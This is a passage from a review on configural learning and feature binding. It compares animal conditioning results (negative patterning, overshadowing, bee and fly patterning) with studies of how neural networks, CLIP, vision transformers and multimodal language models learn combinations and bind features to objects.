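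LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, studied a case where the harder feature is a combination. XOR of the first two of the network's 100 inputs always gave the right answer, and the third input matched that answer on 90% of examples. In a simulation with ten hidden units, the weights from this easy cue grew exponentially and soon dominated, while the weights for XOR stayed small.

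They also proved that when a large network is trained on data with few exceptions to the easy cue, its accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the cue is right and 0% on examples where it is wrong. This happens even after enough training for the network to have learned XOR if the cue were absent. The cue prevents the network from learning the combination, even though the combination is the better predictor.

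The cue starts with a large advantage because its average product with the target is 0.8, while the hidden units initially carry little information about the pair. Both sets of weights grow at first. Once the cue predicts most answers correctly, the errors on those examples shrink, and further learning about XOR depends on the exceptions. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simplified model of a single hidden unit, the XOR weights grow at a rate of 0.40 when 10% of examples are exceptions, but only 0.09 when 1% are.

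The simulated network did learn XOR when there were enough exceptions. Several hidden units began to encode it after about 500 steps, while others continued to encode the easy cue. The network eventually classified both kinds of example correctly.

Animals show a similar effect called overshadowing, in which a noticeable cue reduces learning about a weaker cue presented with it. Suppose food always follows a loud tone and a dim light presented together, and the tone is four times as noticeable. In Rescorla and Wagner's model, the tone ends up with 80% of the associative strength and the light with 20%, because the same prediction error updates both. The light would have reached 100% if it had been trained alone.

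In ordinary overshadowing the two cues predict food equally well, but in the network the neglected combination is more reliable than the cue that suppresses it. The easy cue's advantage comes from the structure of the task, since the network needs only a single weight to use it, whereas loudness is a property of the stimulus. The later stage of training looks more like blocking, because the easy cue has already removed most of the error by the time the pair begins to matter. In Rescorla and Wagner's model, given a unique cue for the pair, the unreliable cue would eventually lose all its strength, but in the network it kept some.

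Configural learning can also depend directly on how noticeable each part is. Fixman and colleagues simulated an experiment by Byrom and Murphy that used a rewarded biconditional discrimination, in which the two cues in a pair were either equally or unequally noticeable. Rescorla and Wagner's model, with a unique cue added for each pair, learned more slowly when the two cues were unequally noticeable. A learner could therefore fail a test of configural learning only because one cue was too hard to notice.

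### New combinations of familiar parts

A network that has learned about many compounds may still respond to a new one by adding up its parts. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, proved this for learners that reweight fixed features, provided the similarity of two stimuli depends only on how many parts they share. If each stimulus has two parts, the response to a pair seen in training is

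f₁(first part) + f₂(second part) + f₁₂(pair)

The last term lets the learner fit any set of outcomes, including XOR. For a pair it has never seen, the learner lacks this term and can only sum the parts. For a new combination of three or more parts, it can also use any smaller combinations it saw in training.

Pearce's theory illustrates the point, even though it assigns strengths only to whole patterns. Suppose an animal trains on AC+, BD+ and AD−, and then sees BC for the first time. BC shares C with AC and B with BD, so each of those patterns contributes a quarter of its strength. The strengths that solve the training task are 8/7 for AC and BD and −4/7 for AD, so the predicted response to BC is 4/7, or about 0.57. An animal that had learned the biconditional rule would expect no reward.

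The same limit rules out some reasoning that people can do, such as inferring that A matches C when A matches B and B matches C. No sum of separate values for two items can represent matching in general. Training conditions also seem to matter. *Examining Reject Relations in Stimulus Equivalence Simulations* (2025) trained network agents to choose the item that went with a sample, then tested them on relations they had not been taught. The agents failed consistently when training gave them little or no information about the wrong choices.

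Lippl and Stachenfeld identified two further problems that arise even when adding the parts is the right approach, one of which they call a memorisation leak. Suppose each part has a value from −4 to 4, the correct answer is the sum, and the learner trains only on pairs that include a zero. If its features give a weight of 40% to each part and 20% to the pair, it learns some of each answer as a fact about that particular pair. That portion doesn't carry over to new pairs, so every new answer is two-thirds of the correct size, such as 4 instead of 6 for 3 and 3. Training on pairs that include any of three values, instead of only zero, raises the fraction to 86%. Units for whole combinations therefore allow a network to learn arbitrary compounds but interfere with generalising to new ones.

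Lotem and Halpern (2025) describe the same trade-off in animals in *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning*. They argue that because the number of possible combinations grows exponentially, storing them all would overload memory, and that it would also harm generalisation. In their theory, which does not use a neural network, a combination becomes permanent only if the animal meets it often enough to outpace forgetting. For example, a memory that gains one unit at each encounter and loses 0.1 per minute will reach a threshold of four if the encounters are five minutes apart, but never if they are an hour apart. A deep network has no such filter and forms units for combinations according to how much they reduce its error.

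The other problem is shortcuts. In one of Lippl and Stachenfeld's tasks, a context determines which of two features gives the right category. The hardest version omits every training example where the first feature indicates category 2 and the second indicates category 1. In two-thirds of the remaining examples, the correct answer is category 1 in the first context and category 2 in the second. A learner can therefore predict the category from the context alone and memorise the exceptions, but this shortcut is always wrong on the omitted examples.

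They then trained convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers on versions of the tasks made from pictures of digits or objects. The networks did better than chance on the easier context tasks and worse than chance on the hardest. In the addition task, their answers to new pairs were too small, as predicted. A convolutional network responded more to the pair as a whole when the two digits were close together, which made its answers to new pairs even smaller. So results for fixed features can also hold for networks whose features change during training, at least on tasks that a learner can solve by adding values for combinations it has seen.

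The theory does not set a limit for all networks. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) reviews two ways to improve performance on new combinations. Designers can build suitable structure into the network or train it on many related tasks so that it learns how to learn. The predictive training of large language models may have a similar effect. For the compound-stimulus criterion, though, responding correctly to a new compound and learning about it are separate abilities. An animal or network could at first respond to a new compound by adding up its parts and still learn the compound's true meaning after a few trials.

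### Conditioning experiments on deep networks

Researchers have begun to run conditioning experiments on deep networks, mostly with single cues. In *Associative Emotional Learning in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Leem, Keil and colleagues (2026) started with VGG-16, a 16-layer image-recognition network, kept its weights fixed, and trained additional layers to rate how pleasant a picture was from 1 to 9. They then showed the network images with a grating (a striped patch) in one corner and an emotional picture in the opposite corner. The network had to give the picture's rating, and the picture was always unpleasant when the grating was tilted at 45° and always pleasant when it was tilted at 135°.

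Before conditioning, the network's ratings for the two gratings alone were 5.37 and 5.48, close to neutral. After conditioning, they averaged 2.31 and 8.01 over ten runs. The effect spread to gratings with similar tilts and, more weakly, to gratings in other corners. Conditioning also worked when the gratings differed in the spacing of their stripes, but not when they differed in contrast.

The picture already predicted its own rating, so it could have blocked learning about the grating. It may have failed to do so because the network's ratings of pictures correlated with people's at only 0.44, which left plenty of error for the grating to reduce.

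The experiment by Leem and colleagues does not test configural learning, although they call the grating and picture together a compound stimulus. The two gratings in the main experiment differ only in tilt, and each tilt has only one outcome, so a weighted sum of suitable visual features would be enough to predict the outcome.

They also report that conditioning overwrote the network's information about tilt. A classifier that could identify the tilt perfectly from the hidden units before conditioning fell to chance afterwards. But this classifier was trained on the responses from before conditioning, and a new one might have succeeded. The network must have kept some information that distinguished the two tilts, since it gave them very different ratings. To test whether the parts of a compound remain available after learning, as Jablonka and Ginsburg's 2025 account requires, an experimenter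 would have to train a new classifier on the changed responses.

Other networks reproduce effects that involve several cues but do not require configural learning. In *Stimulus-to-stimulus learning in RNNs with cortical inductive biases*, Vafidis and Rangel (2024) simulated a recurrent network, whose units feed back to each other. Its learning rule uses only information available at each connection. The network learned 16 pairs of stimuli in about 32 trials per pair and showed both blocking and overshadowing. Vafidis and Rangel do not list patterning among the effects.

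Transformers, the networks behind current language models, can form associations while processing their input, without any change to their weights. They do this through attention, which lets each part of the input draw on earlier parts. *Attention as Conditioning* (Qiao, 2025) showed that one form of attention, DeltaNet, updates its stored associations by exactly Rescorla and Wagner's rule. In small trained networks, earlier training with A reduced learning about B by about 8% with DeltaNet and by 0.2% with a form of attention that does not correct errors. The standard attention used in most language models also showed little or no blocking.

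Qiao represents a compound as the sum of its parts, so a single DeltaNet memory responds to AB with the sum of its responses to A and B. It therefore cannot solve negative patterning if it must also predict no outcome when no cue is present. A transformer with several layers might solve it by forming a new feature for the pair, but none of Qiao's seven predictions tests this. *Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning* (Kolling, Vo and Toneva, 2025) tested full language models, but only on learning that one word or word fragment predicts another. All six models reached 90–100% accuracy after enough repetitions.

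### A patterning test for deep networks

No published study appears to have tested a modern deep network on negative patterning or a biconditional discrimination with the controls that animal researchers use. Studies of XOR and parity use mathematically similar problems, but their inputs are lists of numbers that already separate the features. An experiment with images could test much more of the compound-stimulus criterion's requirements.

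The stimuli could be objects that combine a surface texture (A or B) with an outline (C or D), generated for the experiment so that none of them appeared in the network's earlier training. Their positions should vary at random. The texture should not change the outline or create new shapes where lines cross, the flaw that spoiled an early test on rats.

| Stage | What the network sees | Purpose |
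|---|---|---|
| Matching | Each texture and outline alone, in separate copies of the network | To select parts that the network learns about equally fast |
| Main training | AC+, BD+, AD−, BC−, in equal numbers | To make every part uninformative by itself |
| Companion task | A new texture alone (+), a new outline alone (+), the two together (−) and an empty image (−) | To test negative patterning without the solution that relies on context |
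| Parts | A, B, C and D alone, with no further training | To detect reliance on one part |
| Rearrangement | AC beside BD, or AD beside BC | To test responses to the same four parts in different pairings |
| New pair | Training on EC+, then a test with ED, where E is a new texture | To compare adding with grouping |

After the main training, a network that treats the four parts evenly should respond to each at a similar, intermediate level. A strong response to one part would suggest that the matching had failed or that the network had found a shortcut. In the rearrangement test, a network that represents which texture goes with which outline should predict more reward for AC beside BD than for the other display, while a network that represents only which features are present would respond equally to both.

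The new pair, ED, tests whether the network has learned something more general than four separate facts. Texture E has the same outcome as A when paired with outline C, so a network that groups E with A should predict no reward for ED. Rats grouped chambers in a similar way when they transferred fear from one to another. Pearce's theory, which in effect adds the two parts' contributions, predicts a response of about 0.42 to ED.

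The experimenter should run all this on two versions of the network, one with every layer trainable and one with only the output weights trainable. If both succeed in the main training, their accuracy alone can't show whether the network built a new response to the compound. Recording the hidden layers before and after training would show how much they had changed, and training new classifiers on those recordings could show whether texture and outline were still separately available. The experimenter should also continue training well beyond the first long stretch of chance accuracy, since a network may be close to learning the pairs before its accuracy begins to rise.

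## Keeping features attached to the right object

When each picture shows a single object with a texture and an outline, both features must belong to that object, so a network can learn which objects are rewarded just by detecting which features are present. Negative patterning with a tone and a light is even less demanding, because the two cues need not belong to the same object.

Scenes with two objects are harder because a red square and a blue circle have the same list of features as a red circle and a blue square. The binding problem is the task of working out which features go together.

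The pair unit that helped solve XOR, relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1), does not solve this problem. If x₁ stands for red and x₂ for square, the unit outputs 1 for a red square, but also for a red circle beside a blue square, because both features are in the scene. The unit detects that two features occur together, which is enough for patterning tasks, but its output doesn't show whether they belong to the same object.

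### Why a plain sum loses the pairing

Suppose a network has a vector (a list of numbers) for each feature and represents a scene by adding up the vectors of all the features in it. Then

(red + square) + (blue + circle) = (red + circle) + (blue + square)

so the two scenes produce exactly the same activity. This is a worse problem than XOR, because no number of hidden layers can separate identical inputs. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrate this "superposition catastrophe" with a red apple and a green pear. The network has to mark the pairing before it adds the features together.

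A network can mark which features belong to the same object by having a separate unit for every combination of features. If objects vary in colour, shape, size and texture, with 10 values of each, the network needs 40 units for the separate features but 10,000 (10⁴) for the combinations. Learning about red squares also doesn't carry over to red circles, because they activate a different unit.

Units for pairs of features are cheaper, since six pairs of dimensions with 100 combinations each need only 600 units. But they can fail when objects differ in three ways. Compare these two scenes:

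- a large red square, a small red circle, a small blue square and a large blue circle
- a small red square, a large red circle, a large blue square and a small blue circle

Every possible pair of features, such as large and red or small and square, occurs exactly once in each scene. The pair units therefore respond identically to both scenes, and only units that respond to combinations of three features can distinguish the scenes.

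Tensor products, which the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky introduced for this purpose in 1990, multiply features together before adding. The network multiplies each number in an object's colour vector by each number in its shape vector, which gives a grid, and then adds the grids for all the objects. With one number per feature value, a red square and a blue circle give this grid:

| | Square | Circle |
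|---|---|---|
| **Red** | 1 | 0 |
| **Blue** | 0 | 1 |

For a red circle and a blue square, the 1s are in the other two cells. The network finds the shape of the red object by reading the red row.

In this simple form, the grid again has one unit per combination of features. It needs fewer units if the network multiplies each feature by a label for its object instead of by the object's other features. Forty features and four object labels need only 160 units, and that number grows with the number of objects in view rather than the number of possible combinations.

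Object slots are a special case of this scheme in which each object gets its own set of units. The slots share a format, so the network can compare colours across them. They are also interchangeable, so the network needs a way to stop two slots from taking the same object. Slot Attention does this by making slots compete for parts of the image.

Location can also label which object a feature belongs to. A network can have a copy of each feature unit at every location, so that red on the left is grouped with square on the left. Convolutional networks, the usual kind for image recognition before transformers, work like this. But overlapping objects share a location, and a moving object passes from one set of units to another.

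Timing is another possible way to label which features belong together. Some neuroscientists have proposed that neurons for red and square fire in synchrony, while those for blue and circle fire together at a different moment. This scheme has difficulty with two red objects, because the neurons for red have to fire in synchrony with those for both objects. Greff and colleagues add that spiking neural networks are incompatible with gradient descent, although units with both an angle and a strength can imitate synchrony and still learn by gradient descent.

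Finally, a learner can attend to one object at a time. Only that object's features are then active, so their sum is unambiguous. This needs few extra units but takes longer as the number of objects grows.

### How people bind features

People seem to rely heavily on attention to keep features attached to the right object. According to Anne Treisman and Garry Gelade's 1980 feature integration theory, people register simple features across a whole scene at once but have to attend to an object to combine its features reliably.

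Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, describe the main evidence. People spot a green shape among red ones immediately, however many red ones there are. They take longer to find a green L among red Ls and green Ts as the number of letters grows, because the other letters share its colour or its shape. When people have to answer quickly or their attention is overloaded, they sometimes see illusory conjunctions, such as a red square in a display of a green square and a red circle. People with Balint's syndrome, a neurological disorder, can still perceive features but have trouble combining them correctly.

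These findings are based on what people report seeing, so some binding may still happen without awareness, but they provide a benchmark for networks. If a network has the same limitation, its errors should depend on both the number of objects and how many features they share, and it should tend to recombine features that are present.

### The argument that networks cannot bind

Greff and colleagues argue that ordinary networks generalise poorly to new combinations of familiar parts, and that the underlying reason is that they cannot bind features to objects flexibly. A network's architecture and weights largely determine where information goes, and both stay fixed after training, but the features that belong together change from scene to scene. A network could avoid the superposition catastrophe by learning separate features for each object, but it would then struggle to compare objects or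 to apply what it learned about one to another.

They divide the problem into three parts. A network has to split its raw input into objects, keep each object's features separate, and then use the objects as building blocks, for instance to judge whether one is larger than another. Solving one part does not solve the others. The grid for the red square and the blue circle keeps features separate, but only because someone has already worked out which colour to multiply by which shape.

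A network with fixed weights can still behave flexibly. If it has fixed units for red-and-square at every location, it will respond differently to the two scenes. Transformers are more flexible because their attention depends on the input, so the same weights can connect different parts of different images. Greff and colleagues include such models among those with slots, so their argument is strongest against simple networks in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. Russin and colleagues also note that standard deep networks have no built-in mechanism for binding, but ask whether modern ones have acquired the relevant abilities through training.

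### Matching pictures with words

Many early tests of binding used CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI released in 2021. One network turns a picture into a vector and the other does the same for a caption. Training on 400 million captioned pictures made the two vectors similar when the picture and caption belonged together.

In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) tested CLIP and three similar models on photographs with two captions each. One caption was correct, such as a crouched cat and an open door, and the other swapped the descriptions, as in an open cat and a crouched door. Over 28,748 choices, CLIP chose the correct caption 62% of the time, Flava 73%, X-VLM 87% and BLIP 88%, compared with 50% for guessing. CLIP behaved almost as if each caption were a "bag of words", meaning a list of its words without their order.

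CLIP's training method may explain why. The model learns by picking out the right caption from a batch, and the wrong captions usually mention different things, so it can succeed without learning which adjective goes with which noun. Consistent with this, Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that when they scrambled the captions in two standard collections, most models still matched them to pictures nearly as well. Training with similar pictures and reordered captions as wrong answers substantially improved the models' performance.

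BLIP and X-VLM may have scored highly partly because a model could reject a caption describing an "open cat" without looking at the picture. Lewis, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?*, avoided this problem by using computer-generated cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours. With one object in the picture, CLIP chose the right description from five options 92% of the time.

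With two objects, such as a red cube and a yellow sphere, CLIP's accuracy was 31%, and it did worse on two other sets of combinations (27% and 7%). If the correct answer was "red cube", the five options were "red cube", "red sphere", "yellow cube" and two random descriptions. A model that detected all four features perfectly but not how they were paired would have to guess among the first three options and would be right 33% of the time. CLIP's best result is close to that. Only 1.5% of its errors in that set got both the colour and the shape wrong.

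Lewis and colleagues then trained CLIP further on two-object pictures. Its accuracy rose to 87% on the combinations in the training set but fell to 0.25% on new ones, far below chance. CLIP may have learned to reject the new combinations because they could appear during training only as wrong answers. In that case, the extra training taught it about particular pairs, much like learning a unique cue for each, rather than a general way to bind colours to shapes.

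Yet CLIP's vectors do seem to contain the pairing. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) distinguishes between matching pictures to text and working within either one. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* similarly reports that a probe, a small model trained to read information out of a network, can recover which objects are in a scene from either the picture vector or the text vector alone. It also finds that a scene's vector is roughly the sum of one vector per object.

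Such a sum can preserve the pairing if each object's vector contains something extra for its combination of features. Call the extra part p. The vectors for the two scenes then differ by

p(red, square) + p(blue, circle) − p(red, circle) − p(blue, square)

which will usually not be zero. The picture network and the text network could each have a usable p, but if the two do not correspond, comparing a picture with a caption will still go wrong. CLIP's failures are therefore good evidence that it matches objects to descriptions poorly, and weaker evidence that it does not represent objects.

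### Looking for binding inside vision networks

A vision transformer divides an image into small square patches and computes a vector, or token, for each. Many vision transformers also compute a summary token for the whole image. In *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much information these tokens contain about which features belong to the same object.

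They describe each scene with two lists, one of the features present (F) and one of the objects present (O), where an object is a particular combination of features. The object list determines the feature list, but not the other way round. The binding information in a network's activity Z is the amount by which Z reduces uncertainty about the objects:

I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z)

H(O) is the uncertainty, in bits, before seeing Z, and H(O | Z) is what remains afterwards. Subtracting the information about features, I(F; Z), leaves the part that the feature list cannot explain. Huang and colleagues estimated H(O | Z) from probe errors. A poor probe makes H(O | Z) look larger than it is, so the first measure can underestimate the information in the network.

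The test images each contained 18 coloured shapes, drawn from six colours and six shapes. The uncertainty about the objects was 39.9 bits, but only 7.0 bits concerned which features were present. The network was DINOv2, which learned from images without human labels.

| Tokens | Probe | Binding information recovered | Recovered beyond features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Weighted sum | 14.3% | 0.8% |
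| Summary | Products of pairs of activities | 44.9% | 37.9% |
| Summary | Deep network | 48.5% | 42.4% |
| All patches | Attention, then products | 92.2% | 94.1% |

A weighted sum of the summary token's activities recovers almost nothing about which features belong to the same object. Multiplying activities together recovers far more, which suggests that the network represents objects in something like the tensor-product format. To use this information, a later part of the network would need more than a weighted sum, such as another hidden layer.

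The patches contain nearly all the information about which colour goes with which shape, but the shapes in these images never overlapped. The attention probe almost always selected the patch covering the object in question, then read the object's colour and shape. Most of the binding could therefore have come from location, and the probe itself did some of the combining.

Real objects often cover many patches, so a network also has to represent which patches go together. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to judge whether two patches in a photograph belonged to the same object. Always answering "different" would be right 72.6% of the time. A probe on the large version of DINOv2 reached 90.2%, compared with 84.2% for a network trained on labelled images and 82.9% for CLIP. MAE, which learns by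 filling in missing patches, gave only 76.3%. All four networks are vision transformers, so the differences suggest that binding depends on a network's training task as well as its architecture.

The probe might have been grouping patches by the kind of object, for instance by putting together all patches that look like part of a car. To check, Li and colleagues made an image containing two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. The probe distinguished the individual cars in the middle layers of DINOv2, but increasingly grouped all the cars together in later layers. The information about individual objects was therefore strongest in the middle layers.

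Singal (2026) points out in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* that a probe can also score well by linking neighbouring patches, because two patches from the same object are usually close together. Singal held object size roughly constant and varied the distance between patches. For large objects, a probe on DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, gave two patches a 74% chance of belonging together if they were less than three patches apart, but only 50% if they were 22 to 32 patches apart. Its accuracy on pairs from the same object fell from 97.5% for the smallest objects to 61.6% for the largest.

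The probes were also 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same kind than two of different kinds. The gap remained after Singal matched the pairs for distance and, separately, for object size. Comparing patch similarity alone gave a gap of only 5 to 6 points, so similar appearance does not fully explain the larger gap in the learned signal.

The signal combines how close patches are to each other with whether they show the same kind of thing, but it doesn't label each object separately. That may be enough to learn about a small patterned disc on a plain background. It would be less reliable for two wasps side by side, where the learner has to keep track of which markings belong to which insect.

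Whether overlap interferes with binding depends on the measure. Singal found no effect of occlusion after controlling for object size. Huang and colleagues found that when they raised the camera over a scene of solid shapes, so that the shapes hid less of each other, the pairing recovered by their probe rose from 45% to 59%. They had averaged the patches before applying the probe, which discards the locations that could have distinguished overlapping objects.

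### Testing whether networks use the signal

Probes can extract information from a network that the network itself might not use, a limitation Huang and colleagues acknowledge in their results. A stronger test is to alter the suspected binding signal and see whether the network's answers change as predicted.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, did this with LLaMA, a language model. It read, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and then had to name the city where one of them lives. They proposed that the model adds one label vector to its representations of "Alice" and "France" and another to those of "Bob" and "Thailand":

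representation = content + label

To answer a question about Bob, the model would then look for the country with Bob's label.

They estimated the difference between the two labels by averaging over many examples, then added it to the first country's representation and subtracted it from the second's. This should swap the labels and leave the countries unchanged. Accuracy fell from 99% to 0% for questions about the first person and from 100% to 3% for the second, as expected if the model now linked each person to the other's country. Swapping the labels on the people as well restored accuracy to 97% and 99%. Using random vectors instead of the estimated difference had almost no effect.

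Adding labels works here because the model keeps a separate vector for each word. If it added all the vectors together, the labels would have the same total however the people and countries were paired, and the superposition catastrophe would return. Language models don't always use this mechanism. Feng and Steinhardt found a question-answering task in which the model linked the two items directly.

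Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found that Qwen2-VL, a model that takes both images and text, uses each object's position as the label for its features. To describe an object, the model first locates it and then retrieves the features at that location. They showed the model four objects in a grid and asked for the colour of one shape. Swapping two objects' position signals in the layers that retrieve features made the model report the other object's colour 93–99% of the time.

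They also tested whether a faulty position signal causes binding errors. The model had to identify the one object missing from a description of a grid. It did worse when the objects shared colours and shapes, and its position signals were weaker too. Replacing the signal with an average one from trials in which the objects shared fewer features recovered about half of the lost accuracy:

| Grid | Few shared features | Many shared features | Many shared features, signal replaced |
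|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| 4 × 4 | 79% | 59% | 70% |

Changing the signal can both cause errors and correct them, which is much stronger evidence of binding than a successful probe. The model pairs "red" with "square" because both are at the same location, which it can look up. That is enough to get the pairing right, whether or not it amounts to a unified experience of a red square.

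The evidence that vision transformers use the same-object signal is weaker. Li and colleagues took the part of each patch's vector that they believed encoded binding and shuffled it among the patches of an image. This lowered a score for how well the network outlined individual objects from 35.1% to 28.2%. Replacing that part with its average for the patch's object raised the score to 37.0%. But they assumed that their probe had separated binding from other features. If it had not, shuffling could also have damaged information about colour or texture. They do not claim to have shown that binding improves performance.

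### Errors when scenes are crowded

Campbell and colleagues gave visual search tasks to four leading models of the time: GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5. All four could always tell whether there was a green circle among red ones, even with 50 red ones. When they had to find a green L among red Ls and green Ts, they were right about 90% of the time with five objects but did much worse as the number grew. People show a similar pattern, although experiments on people usually measure response time rather than accuracy.

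The models also made more mistakes when describing scenes whose objects shared features. Campbell and colleagues counted sets of three objects in which one pair shares a colour and another pair shares a shape, such as a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle. These sets allow illusory conjunctions, in this case a yellow X. Errors increased with both the number of such sets and the number of objects.

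The models' counting mistakes are harder to interpret. The models counted identical objects less accurately than objects that all differed, which Campbell and colleagues also attribute to binding. But in a picture of ten identical red circles, a model cannot attach the wrong colour to a shape. The difficulty must be in keeping track of separate objects, which is related to binding but differs from an illusory conjunction.

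In a test of visual analogies, GPT-4v named all the features of a problem correctly 85% of the time when three pairs of objects appeared in one image, and 100% of the time when each pair had its own image. So it could recognise the features, but had trouble when the image was crowded.

Campbell and colleagues compare the models to people who have to answer in a hurry. The comparison is imperfect because the prompts told the models to describe each object before answering. People can solve these tasks when they have time to examine the objects one by one, but the models still made errors when given a chance to do something similar.

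In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in Qwen2.5-VL, a later version of the model that Assouel and colleagues studied. Its representations of coloured letters were most alike when the letters shared a colour or a shape. The pattern of similarities correlated at 0.93 with the pattern expected from separate codes for colour and shape, and at 0.63 with the pattern expected from one code per combination. When the model searched for an object, its attention went mainly to other objects that shared a feature with the target. The reusable features that help a network handle new combinations also seem to cause interference when several objects are present.

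Haputhanthri and colleagues then trained two versions of the model to search for a coloured letter among 50 objects. One answered immediately, while the other first listed objects one at a time with their coordinates, shapes and colours. Both were nearly perfect when there was one target, as in training. Extra targets should make the search easier, but only the version that listed objects still did well when there were more. The other had apparently learned a shortcut that depended on there being exactly one target.

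Counting gave a similar result. Both versions learned to give correct answers when trained on pictures with up to 10 objects, but only the pointing version learned a procedure that also worked for 11 to 15. The direct version's accuracy dropped to 0% for larger numbers.

Pointing involves the model's attention as well as its written answer. In Molmo, a model already trained to point, the researchers replaced the attention pattern for one object with the pattern for another, and the model became more likely to give the second object's coordinates. It also kept track of its progress. When they moved its attention ahead to a later object, it continued from there, but when they moved it back to an earlier one, it did not restart counting from that point.

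No one appears to have published scores on any of these tests for the strongest models of late 2026, and the newest experiments use small models whose internal activity researchers can inspect. The results therefore give a better idea of why binding fails than of how often the best current models get it wrong. Pointing only partly solves the problem for the small models. Haputhanthri and colleagues trained theirs on step-by-step lists of objects, which would be hard to supply for every kind of task. In photographs of real scenes, both versions struggled to count objects even when the number was one they had seen in training.

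## How little machinery configural learning needs

Negative patterning is simpler than processing a crowded scene, and honeybees can learn it with about a million neurons. Biologists know a lot about the circuits involved, so insects are a good way to test Bronfman and colleagues' claim that learning about a compound requires binding through many levels of processing.

### Bees that learn about a colour and a smell

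Birch and colleagues cite a honeybee experiment as their example of behaviour that indicates binding. In 1988, Patricia Couvillon and M. E. Bitterman trained free-flying bees to discriminate between compounds of colours and odours. Mansur, Rodrigues and Mota (2018) point out in *Bimodal Patterning Discrimination in Harnessed Honey Bees* that a flying bee sees a coloured target from a distance but smells it only when close, so it may process the two cues one after the other. To avoid this, they strapped each bee into a tube and presented both cues at the same time. Birch and colleagues also cite this experiment, as a sign that bees combine information from different senses.

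A bee extends its proboscis, or tongue, to drink sugar solution, and it can learn to do so in response to a cue that predicts sugar. One cue was a green or blue screen beside the bee's right eye, and the other was an odour blown over its antennae. Each bee had 10 trials with the colour, 10 with the odour and 10 with both. Before each trial, it spent 30 seconds in the apparatus without sugar. A bee that treated the apparatus itself as a sign of food would often have been wrong, so the bees are unlikely to have used context to solve negative patterning.

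With three minutes between trials, bees learned positive patterning but failed at negative patterning (45 bees per task). With eight minutes, bees learned both, and on average they still responded correctly an hour later.

These averages hide large differences between individual bees. An hour after negative patterning, Mansur and colleagues tested each of the 90 bees that had trained at eight-minute intervals, presenting each stimulus once.

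| What the bee responded to | Number of bees |
|---|---|
| The colour alone and the odour alone, but not the compound (correct) | 22 |
| All three or none | 40 |
| Only the odour alone | 18 |
| The odour alone and the compound | 10 |

Each stimulus appeared only once, so some of the 22 correct bees may have been lucky. But by the end of training, these bees had also responded less to the compound than to its parts. The other 68 responded more often to the compound than to the colour alone, the opposite of what the task requires. So some bees can solve negative patterning with a colour and an odour, but most in this experiment did not.

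Positive patterning gave a similar result, with 24 correct bees out of 90. Mansur and colleagues suggest that bees therefore solve it configurally too, even though adding up the parts would be enough. This is a weak argument, because two tasks can be equally hard for different reasons. Negative patterning also seems to require more than positive patterning. Bees failed at it when trials were close together, and Komischke and colleagues (2003) found that bees learned both tasks when they received odours on both sides, but only positive patterning when they received them on one side.

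### What the mushroom bodies contribute

If bees have a special structure for learning about combinations, the best candidate is the mushroom bodies, a pair of brain regions involved in memory where visual and odour pathways meet. In *Neural substrate for higher-order learning in an insect*, Devaud, Papouin and colleagues (2015) anaesthetised the mushroom bodies. The bees could still distinguish odours and learn simple discriminations between them, but could not learn either kind of patterning. Blocking inhibition where signals enter the mushroom bodies also impaired patterning, but blocking it in the lobes, where signals leave, did not.

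It is surprising that the bees lost positive patterning, since a weighted sum can solve it. In *Olfactory learning without the mushroom bodies*, a simulated bee whose only pathway bypasses the mushroom bodies learned positive but not negative patterning, as expected mathematically. Real bees may use a configural method for both tasks.

Another possibility is that bees need the mushroom bodies whenever the same cue can lead to different outcomes. In both patterning tasks, each odour comes with sugar on some trials and without it on others. The same is true of reversal learning, in which two odours swap outcomes partway through but never appear together. *Fruit flies can learn non-elemental olfactory discriminations* notes that blocking inhibition to the mushroom bodies also impairs reversal learning in bees. Devaud and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that the mushroom bodies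 help with ambiguous cues, but less clear evidence that their role is to combine features.

Larger mushroom bodies may also just make an insect more accurate. *Rapid expansion and visual specialisation of learning and memory centres* reports that two species of butterfly learned positive patterning with coloured feeders, and that the species with larger mushroom bodies was more accurate. Because both species solved the task, and adding the colours' separate effects is enough to solve it, the difference in accuracy is weak evidence about configural learning.

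### Flies, and the case of the worm

Fruit flies can learn configurally, although for almost a decade they seemed unable to. In 2011, Young and colleagues found that flies could solve positive but not negative patterning, and Mansur and colleagues still described them this way in 2018. The experiments in *Fruit flies can learn non-elemental olfactory discriminations* reversed this conclusion in 2020, mainly because the flies received more training.

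In each training cycle, about 30 flies smelled odour A with electric shocks, odour B with shocks and a mixture of the two without shocks, for a minute each. They then chose between two arms of a maze, one with the mixture and one with a single odour. Untrained flies dislike the mixture more than either odour alone, so the experimenters subtracted the score of a second group, that received the same odours and shocks at separate times, from the trained group's score.

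After one cycle, the flies preferred the odours paired with shocks over the safe mixture, as if they had added up the danger of the two odours. After five cycles, they preferred the mixture. With a second pair of odours, they had no clear preference after one cycle but again preferred the mixture after five. The rats in the retrosplenial experiment may have gone through a similar additive phase, though the evidence was weaker.

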